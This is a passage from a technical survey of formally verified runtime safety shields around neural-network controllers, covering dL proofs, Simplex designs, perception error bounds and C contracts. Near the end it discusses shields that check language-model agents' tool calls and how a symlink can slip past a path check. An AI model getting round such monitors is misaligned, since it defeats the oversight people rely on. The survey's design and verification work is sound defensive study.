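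The formula must also refer to quantities that the monitor can read. The rule for separating aircraft needs the positions and velocities of both aircraft, and the data about the other aircraft arrives by radio. Goodloe warns that a closed hardware platform can prevent engineers from observing the required data, and advises them to check early whether the data is available in the specification's coordinate system. They may need more sensors or different data formats, and sometimes they have to change the specification so that it depends only on data they can observe. In Goodloe's experience, this problem often causes delays and frustration, and sometimes stops progress.

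## Case reports: shields proved safe around learned controllers

None of the programs in the previous section supervised a neural network. Researchers who prove safety around learned controllers usually begin with the physics, proving that a rule keeps a model of the car or aircraft safe whatever command the network outputs. Only a few also verify the program that applies the rule.

### Programs that contain differential equations

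Much of this work uses differential dynamic logic, or dL, the logic in which Mitsch and colleagues proved their obstacle-avoidance rule. A dL model is a short program that may contain differential equations. Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *A Formal Safety Net for Waypoint Following in Ground Robots*, introduce it with a robot that drives straight towards a point d metres away and can change its speed v instantly:

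```
go    =  ?(d >= T*V);  v := *;  ?(0 <= v <= V)
stop  =  v := 0
plant =  t := 0;  { d' = -v, t' = 1  &  t <= T }
model =  ((go ∪ stop); plant)*
```

A question mark introduces a test, and only runs that pass it continue. `v := *` gives v an arbitrary value. In the plant, the distance then shrinks at rate v for up to T seconds. ∪ allows either branch, and the star on the whole step repeats it any number of times. `v := *` is enough to describe a learned controller, because the proof has to work for every value the controller might output.

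The safety claim is

d ≥ 0 → [model] d ≥ 0.

The square brackets mean that the condition that follows them holds after every run of the program inside. *From Zonotopes to Proof Certificates* (2025) gives the same definition. Because a run of the plant may end at any moment up to T, "after every run" covers every moment of the drive. The proof is the same induction as for shields in general, with d ≥ 0 as the invariant. Stopping leaves the distance unchanged, and going reduces it by at most TV metres, which the test has already shown to be available.

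### From the proof to a monitor formula

A shield must carry out the tests in the model on real commands. ModelPlex, a method built into the prover KeYmaera X, derives the necessary formula from the control part of the model. It writes v⁺ for the proposed new speed and asks which values of v⁺ the model could have produced. A choice between branches becomes "or", a test becomes a condition, and an assignment becomes an equation. For the robot, the result is

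v⁺ = 0, or (d ≥ TV and 0 ≤ v⁺ ≤ V).

If V is 2 m/s and T is 0.1 s, TV is 0.2 m. The formula then accepts a command of 1.5 m/s at a distance of 1 m, but only 0 m/s at 0.15 m. The safety proof covers any command that satisfies the formula, because the model allows the same choice.

The formula contains no differential equations, so a developer could use it as a postcondition:

```c
ensures *cmd == 0 || (d >= T*V && 0 <= *cmd <= V);
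```

A contract verifier would then have to verify only the code. As with the braking shield, the developer would also need a postcondition requiring the shield to let acceptable commands through.

ModelPlex can also derive a formula that compares the observed motion with the equations. In this example, the formula requires that the distance has shrunk by no more than vT since the last command. If it has shrunk by more, the real robot doesn't match the model, and the safety proof no longer applies to it.

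### A safety net for following waypoints

Bohrer and colleagues applied this method to a robot that accelerates, brakes and drives along arcs from one waypoint to the next. They proved that the robot obeys the waypoint's speed limit whenever it is close to the waypoint, and that it can always reach the waypoint. Neither theorem rules out a collision, because a planner outside the proof chooses the waypoints.

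On a straight path, the monitor formula for slowing down resembles the rule for the braking car. The robot may accelerate at a if

vT + aT²/2 + ((v + aT)² − h²)/(2B) + ε ≤ distance to the waypoint,

where h is the speed limit at the waypoint and ε is the permitted deviation from the path. For a robot at 20 m/s with T = 0.1 s, B = 5 m/s², a limit of 10 m/s and a tolerance of 1 m, a command of 1 m/s² needs a distance of 33.4 m. Commands that already keep the robot within the limit don't need this check.

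The proofs took specialists a lot of work. The safety theorem needed 279 manual interactions with KeYmaera X, and the theorem about reaching the waypoint needed 589, though the prover carried out tens of thousands of further steps automatically. Bohrer and colleagues write that finding the invariants "takes human ingenuity". The theorems leave the acceleration limits, tolerance and control period as symbols, so engineers can use the monitor on another robot of the same kind without a new proof.

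The team tested the monitor in a driving simulator with two conventional controllers at several speeds, and with human drivers for comparison. The formula for commands failed for at most 4.7% of them. The formula for the motion failed in 4% to 41% of checks on two of the courses. On the third, which had wide, fast curves, it failed in 66% of checks for the controllers that finished and 48% for the humans.

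After such a failure the robot brakes, but without the full guarantee. No safety violations occurred in the simulations. Bohrer and colleagues say that the guarantees apply most of the time, which is true of the first two courses but not the third. The theorems also assume perfect sensors.

The follow-up *Safe and Resilient Practical Waypoint-following for Autonomous Vehicles* (Lin, Mitsch and colleagues, 2022) gave the steering to a neural network that had learned to imitate a conventional path-following controller. The network drove well on a simulated L-shaped track, but the monitor still raised alarms, for example when the car corrected a large deviation gently. The dL model was too simple to include wheel slip or counter-steering. Triggering the fallback on every alarm would have constantly interrupted the network.

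Lin and colleagues therefore added a second monitor, which calculates where the car could go in the next few moments. If the dL formula fails but this monitor detects no danger, the network stays in control. On two other tracks, the car drove off the road under the network alone but stayed on it with both monitors and the fallback.

This shield was more practical than the one from 2019, but its proof was weaker. While the car violated the dL formula, the induction didn't apply, and the second monitor looked only a limited time ahead. The fallback was an optimiser with no safety proof, whereas the earlier robot braked. The monitor also used ordinary floating-point values, so the guarantee didn't cover rounding errors.

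### NASA's framework for untrusted controllers

Researchers at NASA's Langley Research Center proved a general theorem about Simplex in the interactive prover PVS, using a version of dL that they had built into it. Slagel, White and colleagues, in *A Formal Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance*, describe a system that keeps its untrusted controller while a switching condition M holds and otherwise uses its fallback. To prove that a safety property S always holds, the user chooses a handover condition G and proves three statements:

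1. At the start, S holds, and so does M or G.
2. From any safe state, every run of the untrusted controller between two checks preserves S and ends with M or G true.
3. From any state where G holds, the fallback preserves S forever.

If M fails, G must therefore hold, and the fallback can take over safely. G serves as a recoverable set, and the user has to find it.

In the example, a car starts from rest and must not enter a zone in front of a wall. An unknown controller accelerates it at up to A, and the fallback brakes at A. Suppose the zone begins 100 m ahead and A is 4 m/s². At full acceleration, the car reaches 20 m/s at the halfway point and then needs exactly the remaining 50 m to stop. The handover condition is therefore a position of at most 50 m and a speed of at most 20 m/s.

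If the monitor checks only every half second, switching to the fallback at the halfway point is too late. The car could pass that point just after a check and accelerate for almost another half second. By then it would be at 60.5 m, travelling at 22 m/s, and it would stop 21 m inside the zone. The fallback therefore has to take over at the first check after the car passes 40.5 m. Slagel and colleagues report that work on the proof was crucial in finding the limit on the time between checks.

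*A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, a later paper by the same team, covers three drone examples: following another drone, moving aside for oncoming traffic, and staying inside a circular area. For the follower, the proof again revealed a limit on the time between checks, (Vmax − Vmin)/A, where Vmax and Vmin are the drones' highest and lowest speeds. The paper also adds rules for returning control to the untrusted controller. One of them establishes only that some run of the system regains the switching condition, not that every run does.

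In both papers the untrusted controller can be a neural network, because the proofs use only limits on its speed or acceleration. But the monitor, switch and fallback are parts of a mathematical model, so an engineer would still have to write them as a program and verify that program.

### Proving that the network never needs the shield

*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) proves in advance that a network always satisfies the monitor formula, instead of checking each command during operation. The method, VerSAILLE, starts from a dL proof and its invariant. A network verifier then searches for an input that satisfies the invariant but for which the network outputs a command that violates the formula. If it finds none, the network can replace the controller in the dL model, the safety theorem still holds for unlimited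 time, and a shield using this formula would never intervene.

Monitor formulas usually contain products such as v², but standard neural network verifiers accept only linear conditions. The team's second method, Mosaic, divides the possible inputs into regions and approximates each curve with straight segments. It then checks suspected violations against the original formula, because the approximation itself causes some of them.

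The hardest test was a set of networks, each with six layers of 45 neurons, that issue instructions to pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. Teuber and colleagues covered the case where the other aircraft flies level, and checked the networks separately for each of eight possible previous instructions. The networks were safe after "do not climb" and "do not descend" but unsafe after the other six. In one case, a pilot who was climbing was instructed to descend, and the two aircraft came dangerously close six seconds later. Each complete check took between about 17 minutes and five and a half hours.

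In another experiment, a network steering an airship in wind performed very well on average but was provably unsafe in large parts of its input space. The dangerous winds were rare, so tests had not revealed this.

A shield built from the same formula could override the network in these cases and, unlike the proof, would stay valid after the network is retrained. The proof also treats the network as an exact mathematical function, so it has the rounding problem that Manino and colleagues describe. These networks, with 270 neurons, were the largest the team had verified. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) is one example of continued work on the controllers themselves.

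### Checking the fallback's plan at run time

Most Simplex shields need a fallback controller already proved safe. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2020) keeps this requirement, but adds a step that retrains the network while the fallback is in control and then returns control to the network.

They also found that a network can learn badly behind a shield. They trained controllers to balance a pendulum, using two learning algorithms. When the shield replaced each unsafe command and the network learned from the replacement, the trained network issued an unsafe command in all 1,000 test runs. When the network instead received a penalty for its own unsafe command, it issued none. A shield that makes training safe may therefore produce a controller that depends on the shield.

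Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, remove the need for a proved fallback. The fallback may be a neural network or contain errors, because the shield checks each of its plans before relying on it. In every control period:

1. The main controller proposes a command.
2. The fallback extends it to a complete plan, for example "accelerate now, then brake to a standstill".
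3. The shield simulates the plan. If the plan keeps the system safe forever, the shield stores it in place of the old one.
4. The shield sends the first command of the stored plan and removes it from the plan. When only one command is left, the shield keeps repeating it.

The safety proof is short. The shield always has a safe plan because it replaces its current plan only with one that has passed the check. If the fallback fails or a check takes too long, the shield keeps following the old plan.

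In the larger of two simulated case studies, groups of F-16s flew towards one another. The main controller sent each aircraft straight across a circle, and the fallback used neural networks designed for encounters between two aircraft. With three aircraft and no plan checks, two came within 175 feet of each other. With the checks, the aircraft stayed at least 1,602 feet apart, above the required minimum of 1,500 feet. In a test with 15 aircraft, the smallest distance was 1,500.5 feet.

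The shield must run its check in every control period. For seven simple robots, it needed about 2 milliseconds to calculate all the positions they might reach under small disturbances. The F-16 model was slower. A laptop simulated one aircraft 55 times faster than real time, so a 60-second plan for 15 aircraft would take about 16 seconds unless several processors shared the work. But the controllers choose a new command every two seconds. A slow check leaves the system safe but prevents the main controller's commands from being carried out.

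The theorem also assumes that the system starts with a safe plan, that the plant model is accurate and that the shield's check is correct. The check can simulate only a finite time, so its correctness depends on an argument that the system stays safe after the plan ends. For the F-16s, the shield accepts a plan if the aircraft finish nearly level and have been moving apart for several seconds, which is safe if they then keep flying straight.

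### What remains to prove about the program

The designs put the physical argument in different places, so a contract verifier would have different things left to prove about a shield written in C or Rust.

| Design | Physical argument | Left to prove about the program |
|---|---|---|
| Braking shield with contracts | Lemmas beside the code, or a proof on paper | That the code meets its contract |
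| Monitor formula, as in Lin and colleagues | dL proof in KeYmaera X | That the code evaluates the formula correctly, including rounding, and that the fallback is safe |
| NASA framework, Slagel and colleagues | dL proof in PVS | That the monitor, switch and fallback match the model, including the time between checks |
| Black-Box Simplex, Mehmood and colleagues | Simulation in every period | That the simulator is right, that the stored plan stays intact and that each accepted plan is safe forever |

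A shield built from a monitor formula is the easiest to verify with contracts, because its program may need no loops. A Black-Box Simplex shield is the hardest, because its simulator needs loop invariants and limits on rounding errors, and frame clauses have to show that nothing else overwrites the stored plan. The fallback's plans need no contract, but the fallback must not be able to delay the shield or write to its memory.

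Newer tools generate more of the shield automatically. *CESAR* (2023) finds the conditions under which each action in a dL model is safe, such as the distance at which a train may still accelerate. *Hybrid Game Control Envelope Synthesis* (2025) and *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) continue this work. Maderbacher and colleagues instead calculate the states the fallback can reach, continuing until no new ones appear. If the learned controller proposes a command that leads outside this set, their system tries to prove the new states safe as well or to repair the fallback.

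The guarantees of these synthesised shields still concern models. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, proves that a shield never runs out of permitted actions in a decision process with uncertain probabilities. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) uses collected data to enlarge a shield, and accepts the larger version only after it passes a test on separate data. Its guarantee is probabilistic, and a contract on the shield's code could not strengthen it.

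### Joining the model and the code

The 2019 waypoint study did connect the two levels. Its toolchain, *VeriPhy*, turns a dL model with a safety proof into machine code and proves that the safety result carries over. It must account for the differences between real numbers and machine arithmetic, and between a model that allows many choices and a program that makes one. Because the real world can differ from the model's equations, it also generates a monitor that checks the motion as the system runs. The rounding proofs use interval arithmetic, which calculates with a lower and an upper limit for each number. *Verified Execution for Differential Dynamic Logic* explains that a second prover, Isabelle/HOL, checks these proofs. The waypoint study ran the compiled monitor only with conventional controllers and human drivers.

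A more recent proof joins a dL model to ordinary source code. In *Heterogeneous Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Ulbrich and colleagues, 2025; final version June 2026), a Java program brakes a car in front of a stop sign. The team used KeY, a verifier for Java, to prove what amounts to a function contract, under which the program brakes fully whenever the gap is too small and otherwise may choose any acceleration within the limits. The program also leaves the constants for acceleration, braking and time unchanged, as a frame clause would require. The team separately used KeYmaera X to prove that a car driven this way never passes the sign.

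The Java program stores distance in whole centimetres, while the dL model uses exact real values. The Java condition therefore adds 1 cm/s to the measured speed and subtracts 1 cm from the gap, margins larger than any error from rounding to the nearest unit. In the braking-car example at 20 m/s, the exact rule requires a gap of 42.814 m before the car may accelerate, and the Java program requires 42.87 m. The combined logic links the two proofs in a loop where the Java program runs, the car moves for up to T seconds, and the program receives the rounded readings for its next run.

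The team proved the rules of the combined logic correct in Isabelle, but only sketches the combined proof for the car and leaves a practical tool to future work. The Java controller is written by hand, but its contract doesn't require that. A Java shield around a neural network could meet the same contract, and the proof about the car would then apply to it. A developer who knew contracts could verify the Java part while a control engineer handled the dL part, provided they agreed on the braking condition and the units.

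Other researchers generate the code from the formula. *HELIX* (Zaliva, Zakowski and colleagues, 2026) starts with a formula over real numbers and translates it in stages into LLVM IR, a low-level language that many compilers use. Its main example is a safety monitor for a robot. Proofs in the Coq proof assistant show that the program preserves the formula's meaning, with an analysis of how far floating-point results can differ from exact ones. HELIX verifies each transformation that an existing optimiser chooses, so nobody has to trust the optimiser. *HpC* (2025) cites a 2024 method by Wang, Ji and colleagues that generates verified C code from models of mixed physical and digital systems.

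As with the Lola and Copilot tools, the developer does not have to write most of the annotations, but someone still has to prove that the formula keeps the robot safe.

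## Tests of shields that depend on cameras and estimated state

At 20 m/s, the braking rule requires a gap of 42.814 m before the car may accelerate. Suppose the true gap is 42 m, but the sensor, which can be wrong by up to 2 m, reads 44 m. The shield then allows a command to accelerate. One period later the car is 39.99 m from the obstacle and needs 40.804 m to stop, so it will crash even if it brakes at 5 m/s² from then on. The braking rule is correct and the code meets its contract, but the contract doesn't prevent the crash because it refers to the sensor reading instead of the true gap.

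The remedy mentioned earlier is to subtract the largest possible error from every reading. With 2 m subtracted, the shield brakes unless the reading is at least 44.814 m, so it brakes at a reading of 44 m. In the C program, the developer would replace `d` with `d - 2000` in the code and the predicate, and the proof would be no harder. But the safety argument now depends on the 2 m bound. If the sensor is occasionally wrong by 3 m, it can read 45 m at a true gap of 42 m, and the car crashes as before.

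The speed reading matters as well as the distance reading. A car at 21 m/s needs a gap of 47.054 m, and a speed reading that is 1 m/s too low makes the shield underestimate that gap by more than 4 m. Delay also matters, because at 20 m/s a distance reading that is 0.2 seconds old is 4 m too long.

### Why a camera has no simple error bound

When a neural network estimates distances from camera images, it is hard to find an error bound that is both true and small enough to be useful. Some failures, such as missing an obstacle, can't be measured as an error of a particular size. The list of distances then has no entry for the obstacle, and the shield passes the command just as it did for the empty list in the C example. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, simulated a car whose cruise control used one network to find vehicles and another to find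 the lane. In one of their bad-weather scenes, the vehicle-finding network did not detect a vehicle at all.

Unfamiliar scenes cause errors that look like normal readings. TaxiNet, a network used in several studies, estimates from a camera image how far a taxiing aircraft is from the runway's centreline. *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2022) describes a case in which the network misidentified a runway marking as the centreline and the aircraft steered off the runway. When the researchers covered the marking with an artificial patch in the image, the aircraft completed its route. Checking that the estimate was within a plausible range would probably not have caught the error, because a small distance from the wrong line is still within that range.

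Errors also persist from one image to the next. For example, fog that hides a vehicle in one image will probably hide it in the next. If a detector missed a vehicle in 5% of images and the misses were independent, it would miss the vehicle in five consecutive images about one time in three million, and a shield could safely ignore such runs. Correlation between misses makes these runs more likely. At ten images per second, a car travelling at 20 m/s covers 10 m during five misses.

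*Assuring Safety of Vision-Based Swarm Formation Control* (2022) warns that a single error bound set for the worst conditions can be far too cautious. In its tests, drones estimated their relative positions from camera images at five simulated fog levels. The error bound grew with distance, and much faster in thicker fog. A bound that depends on the conditions would let the shield use a small margin on clear days. The car at 20 m/s would need a reading of 45.0 m if readings were at most 5% too long, and 51.4 m if they were up to 20% too long. But the shield needs a reliable measurement of the fog to choose between the two.

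### Learning the bound from data

Researchers have tried to measure bounds on a network's state estimates by testing it on many images. They call the result a perception contract, which gives a set of estimates that the network might produce for each true state. Miao and colleagues require that the network's estimate always lie in the set, which they call conformance, and that the controller keep the system safe for every estimate in the set.

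A contract verifier could help with the second condition, but conformance depends on the network and the world. *Refining Perception Contracts* (2023), which studies automatic landing by camera, accepts that real perception systems are unlikely to conform perfectly and estimates how often they do. It chooses the number of test images with Hoeffding's inequality. For n independent images, the probability that the measured conformance rate exceeds the true rate by ε or more is at most

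exp(−2nε²).

This calculation calls for about 23,000 test images to be 99% sure that the true rate of readings within the contract is less than one percentage point below the measured rate. Even at a true rate of 99%, a shield that takes ten readings per second would get one outside the contract every ten seconds on average. The calculation assumes that the test images come from the same conditions as the later drives, so its result doesn't cover unfamiliar runway markings.

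At run time the shield needs the true state but has only the estimate, so Miao and colleagues invert the contract. They calculate the set of true states that could have produced each estimate, and the controller acts on the most dangerous one. If a reading of 44 m could come from any gap between 41 and 46 m, the car behaves as if the gap were 41 m.

The test used 45 simulated scenarios in which the original cruise control had violated safety. The correction kept the car safe in 33 of them (73%) and increased the completion time by only 2.8% on average. It failed in the other 12, probably because the calculated set did not always contain the true state. Since the test included only known failures, the 73% doesn't measure how often the corrected car would drive safely overall.

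The set came from a Bayesian neural network, which produces a range of answers with probabilities, so a shield that relied on it would have a precondition that depends on a second learned component. *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (Sun, Yang and Mitra, 2023) also learns a set of values that contains the true one with high probability. A quadcopter using the learned set landed safely on its pad, while the same task failed with a control algorithm that ignored perception error. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) applies a related statistical method, conformal prediction, to a simulated taxiing task with 15 possible positions and headings. These methods make the sensor assumption measurable, but their bounds hold only with some probability, and a function contract has to treat the bound as a fact.

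### The embedding gap

Could somebody prove the error bound instead of measuring it? Network verifiers can prove statements about a network's inputs and outputs, but a safety property refers to metres and obstacles. Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2025), in *Vehicle*, call the missing link between the two the embedding gap. They describe a program that relies on a network, with one piece of code that converts real-world quantities into the network's input and another that converts its output back. A safety proof then needs three results:

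1. The whole system is safe if the network and its conversion code together satisfy some property stated in real-world terms.
2. They satisfy it if the network alone satisfies a property stated in terms of its own inputs and outputs.
3. This particular network satisfies that property.

Interactive theorem provers suit the first result and network verifiers suit the third, but neither suits the second. Network verifiers can't analyze arbitrary conversion code, and users of an interactive prover would have to write out a property with possibly tens of thousands of unlabelled inputs.

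Their example is a car on a straight road 6 m wide, in a crosswind that changes by at most 1 m per time step. Its position sensor is wrong by at most 0.25 m. A small network receives the current reading s and the previous reading s′ and outputs c, a change in sideways velocity. From the equations of motion, the car's next position is

(c + 2s − s′) − 2r + r′ + w,

where r and r′ are the errors in the two readings and w is the change in the wind. The errors contribute at most 0.75 m and the wind 1 m. If the network keeps the bracket below 1.25 m in either direction, the car stays less than 3 m from the centre, which is on the road. Sensor error takes up a quarter of the available room. With a sensor that could be wrong by 0.5 m, the network would have to keep the bracket within 0.5 m.

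The network receives scaled values, though, rather than metres. The conversion code adds 4 to each reading and divides by 8, so 3.25 m becomes 0.90625. Anyone writing the network property by hand would have to convert every number, and if a colleague later changed the scaling to (x + 5)/10, 0.90625 would mean 4.06 m. The proof would still succeed but would no longer describe the car.

The Vehicle language lets the user write the property once, in metres. Its compiler translates the property into queries for a network verifier, a training objective, and a statement that the prover Agda can use in the proof about the car. It also stores a fingerprint of the network file, so the Agda proof fails if somebody retrains the network without verifying it again.

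Daggitt and colleagues call the car a toy scenario and assume its 0.25 m sensor bound throughout. They also say that Vehicle is not easily applicable to computer vision, which lacks clear criteria for a correct answer. For the braking car, the conversion code would have to turn "an obstacle 42 m ahead" into every image a camera might record of it, in any weather. Nobody can write that function, so the second result cannot be obtained for a camera, and the developer must again rely on measurement.

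### Monitoring a taxiing aircraft

Researchers at NASA and Boeing tried to detect such failures while the system runs. *Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components*, by He, Schumann and Yu, describes their monitor for a taxiing system in a flight simulator. A network estimates the aircraft's distance and angle from the centreline, and a simple controller steers accordingly.

They first used simulated runs to find out when the system fails. They counted a run as successful if the aircraft stayed within 40 feet of the centreline. The success rate was satisfactory only between about 9 a.m. and 1 p.m. The training images had been brighter than the early-morning ones, and by 3 p.m. the aircraft's own shadow was in the picture. They then simulated dirt on the lens as a black square. The square did no harm in many places, but it carried a high risk near the horizon and in an area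 close to the front wheel.

The monitor uses these findings through a conventional program that locates dark patches in the image and compares them with the map of risky areas, which avoids shutting the network down for harmless dirt. Other rules cover the aircraft's movement. One raises an alarm if the estimated heading error exceeds 10 degrees and stays large for about ten seconds. Such delays prevent false alarms from brief glitches, but they also let the aircraft drift further before an alarm. At the monitor's speed limit of 5 m/s, an aircraft pointing 10 degrees off course moves almost 9 m sideways in ten seconds.

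The monitor reads wheel speed, steering angle, the time, and the brightness, contrast and blockage of the image. The safety property concerns the distance from the centreline, and for that the monitor uses the network's own estimate. If the network followed the wrong line, as in the runway marking case, the monitor would receive the same wrong distance. He and colleagues note that a realistic version would add signals such as GPS and runway maps. Their design includes a switch to a fallback, but they report no runs that test it.

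*Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2024) tested a fallback for TaxiNet. A failure detector examines each image, and the aircraft slows down when the detector raises an alarm. If alarms continue, the aircraft may stop. In the simulated examples, the aircraft left the runway under the network alone and stayed on it with the fallback. Adding the detector slowed the system from 33 to 25 runs per second. The detector predicted failures poorly on a runway with yellow lines because its training data contained no such runway, so a learned detector can miss the scenes in which the network it monitors fails.

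*Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) presents another design, a guard that checks a rule on the network each time the network processes an image and aborts after a set number of consecutive failures. The study models the aircraft with and without this guard and calculates the probabilities of an error and of an abort. These probabilities help a developer decide how many consecutive failures to tolerate, provided the measured error rates also hold on the real runway.

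### A robot with lidar and a satellite with a known position

Lidar measures distances with laser light, so a shield that uses it doesn't need a network to estimate an obstacle's distance. Yang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Case Study*, used lidar on a simulated Turtlebot, a small wheeled robot. A network with two layers of 64 neurons had learned to drive the robot round a corner by training on 100 demonstrations without obstacles. The researchers then put obstacles of random size in the robot's path.

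Every 0.2 seconds, a tool called POLAR-Express calculated all the positions the robot might reach in the next few steps if the network stayed in control. If this region overlapped an obstacle, a fallback controller steered the robot around the obstacle, and the network regained control once the region was clear. The fallback was in control for 27% of the journey with a look-ahead of 10 steps and for 32% with 30 steps. The longer look-ahead detected obstacles earlier, but the calculation could take longer than the 0.2 seconds available. The robot's top speed is 0.22 m/s, so it moves less than 5 cm between checks, while a car at 20 m/s would move 4 m.

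This monitor uses the network's weights as well as the sensor data, so it needs access to the controller's internals, and the amount of computation it needs depends on the network. A program estimates the robot's position from a map and the laser scan, and the monitor's calculation starts from that single point, with no allowance for error. The calculation also treats the obstacle positions as exact. Yang and colleagues assume that the fallback is safe, but acknowledge that it could lead the robot into a state from which the network cannot recover.

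Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, instead check neural certificates. A neural certificate is a second network, often trained alongside the controller, that assigns a number to each state. The number must be negative in every unsafe state and at least zero in every starting state, and the system must never be able to cross from the non-negative states to the negative ones. A certificate with these properties proves safety, much like a recoverable set. But training doesn't guarantee these properties, and verifying them for all states can take too long.

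Their monitor verifies the certificate only for the states that the system could reach soon. If the monitor receives the state every ε seconds and the fail-safe needs h seconds to act, each check covers the next 2ε + h seconds: up to ε for the check itself, another ε until the next result arrives, and h for the fail-safe. If every check finishes in time, the monitor raises the alarm before the system reaches a state in which the certificate is invalid.

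The test simulated one satellite approaching another from 323 random starting points, with a new command every 0.1 seconds. A conventional verifier had proved two small certificates in 50 and 253 seconds but had not proved a larger one after two hours. The monitor found violations in that larger certificate, and its checks took less than 16 milliseconds per step on average. For the largest certificate, which was known to be faulty, the monitor found violations from only 5 starting points when it looked ahead 4 seconds, but from 181 when it looked ahead 20 seconds. A faulty certificate can therefore seem sound for a long time if the system stays away from the states where the certificate fails.

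The monitor needs only the limits on the controller's commands, not access to the controller itself. However, it reads the satellite's exact position and velocity and relies on the equations of motion. With a camera, it would have to start each check from a set of possible states. The region to verify would grow, and the guarantee would again depend on whether the set contained the true state.

### An independent measurement

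If the network's estimate can't be trusted, the shield can use another sensor. The aviation standard F3269-21, ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), applies this idea by dividing data into "assured", meaning that sufficient evidence of rigour exists, and "unassured". Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues explain in *ASTM F3269* that the monitor and the fallback may use unassured data only after it has passed through a component called the input manager.

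The input manager has to reject or mark values outside their permitted range, such as a compass heading above 360 degrees. It must check all data for dynamic consistency by comparing independently measured variables using a known model of behaviour. It must also attach quality attributes, such as accuracy and latency, to its outputs. The designer has to quantify every delay from the sensor to the end of the recovery. The standard recommends safety margins but sets no minimum accuracy, so the designer would still be responsible for the 2 m in the braking example.

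Consistency checks catch only some errors. At a steady 20 m/s, the distance to a stationary obstacle should fall by 2 m every 0.1 seconds, so a camera that reports 44 m twice in a row fails the check. A camera that reports 44, 42 and 40 m when the true distances are 42, 40 and 38 m passes, because its error is always 2 m. The check also misses a vehicle that the network never detects, because there are no readings to compare. Only a second measurement of the distance, for example by radar, could reveal these errors.

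The shield can then use the smaller of the two distances. In ACSL, with a ghost variable for the true gap, the benefit looks like this:

```c
//@ ghost int true_gap;

/*@ requires camera <= true_gap + 2000
          || radar  <= true_gap + 2000;
    assigns  \nothing;
    ensures  \result <= true_gap + 2000; */
int nearer(int camera, int radar) {
  return camera < radar ? camera : radar;
}
```

The precondition now requires only that, at each moment, at least one of the two readings, camera or radar, is no more than 2 m too long. A verifier can prove this function easily. The earlier shield could also use both readings without a new contract, since the radar distance could be another entry in the list.

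The precondition remains an assumption about the world. If each sensor misses one obstacle in a hundred, and the misses are independent, both miss the same obstacle only once in ten thousand. When heavy rain affects both sensors, they miss the same obstacle more often than that. The car will also brake whenever either sensor reports an obstacle that isn't there. The second sensor also has to measure the right thing, since GPS and a map can locate the centreline of a runway but can't detect a vehicle parked on it.

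It also matters when the shield uses the second measurement. *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* includes a fallback that estimates the aircraft's position with GPS. The fallback takes over only after the image-based detector raises an alarm, and that detector had trouble with yellow lines. A shield that compared the GPS position with the network's estimate in every period would not need to recognise unusual images.

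### Tool calls by language-model agents

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model chooses software functions, known as tools, and fills in their arguments. An agent in an online shop might propose to refund £40 on a particular order. A shield can stand between the agent and the payment system, and it has no measurement problem with the proposal itself, because the tool's name and the amount are exact data. An illustrative contract could state the shop's limit in pence:

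```c
/*@ requires 0 <= refunded <= paid;
    assigns  \nothing;
    ensures  \result == 1 <==> 0 < amount <= paid - refunded; */
int may_refund(int amount, int paid, int refunded) {
  return 0 < amount && amount <= paid - refunded;
}
```

The proof needs no plant model or error bound, and it covers every amount the language model could propose. Refusing a refund is also usually a safe fallback, whereas a car can't always stop. Refusal is riskier in the middle of a sequence of actions, such as when an agent has withdrawn money from one account but not yet paid it into another.

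The hard part is making the policy precise. Suppose the shop's written rule is to give reasonable refunds to customers whose goods arrived damaged. Somebody has to choose a formula for "reasonable", such as a limit of £50. The developer must also decide whether the limit applies to each refund or to each customer, because a limit on each refund would still let an agent give one customer ten refunds of £50. A limit per customer needs a stored total, and the contract has to relate that total to the earlier calls.

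"Damaged" is harder to check, because the monitored value can again differ from the real one. If the tool has an argument called `reason`, the shield can read the word "damaged" there without error. But the language model wrote that word, perhaps because the customer claimed it, and the shield has no data from the parcel itself. Requiring a warehouse employee to confirm the damage would provide an independent measurement, as radar does for the car.

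The shield also relies on an assumption about what each tool does. A rule that lets an agent delete files only in a temporary folder might check that the path begins with the folder's name. If that folder contains a link to the customer database, the link's path passes the check, and the tool may follow the link and delete the database. The developer therefore needs a contract for the tool as well as the shield, and someone has to show that the tool meets it.

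## Experiments with people who write and read specifications

A contract is only useful if someone can write it, get a verifier to accept it and notice when it is wrong. Researchers have tested these skills in separate studies, by asking students to annotate small programs and try to prove them correct, or by asking volunteers to read a finished specification and judge what it allowed. None of the participants worked on a shield, but some of the tasks closely resemble parts of that work.

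### Learning Why3 in four weeks

Companies that worked with researchers at Radboud University doubted that their software engineers could learn verification tools. Schoolderman, Smetsers and van Eekelen, in *Is Deductive Program Verification Mature Enough to be Taught to Software Engineers?*, tested this doubt on 22 master's students. They taught Why3 as half of an elective course on software analysis, in four weekly lectures, each followed by an exercise of up to six hours. They left out Hoare logic, the theory behind contracts and loop invariants, and explained only enough for students to see roughly what the tool was doing. The students knew about preconditions and postconditions but had little experience with invariants. Two thirds of survey respondents rated their mathematical skill at 3 or lower out of 7.

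The students then worked in 11 teams of two and had four weeks to verify a real C function. They had to rewrite it in Why3's language, write a contract and prove that the rewritten function satisfied it. Nine teams chose `strlcat`, which appends one string to another without writing past the end of the available memory.

This function raises some of the same problems as the braking shield. It fails if the two strings overlap in memory, so the successful teams either put the strings in separate arrays or added a precondition like the shield's `\separated` clause. If the caller passes a size that is too small, the function doesn't join the strings and may not produce a valid string. Some teams excluded this case with a precondition, and others wrote a separate postcondition for it. Several teams described where a string ends by passing the position of its final zero as a ghost argument. Another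 team instead stated that such a position exists, and its proof was much harder.

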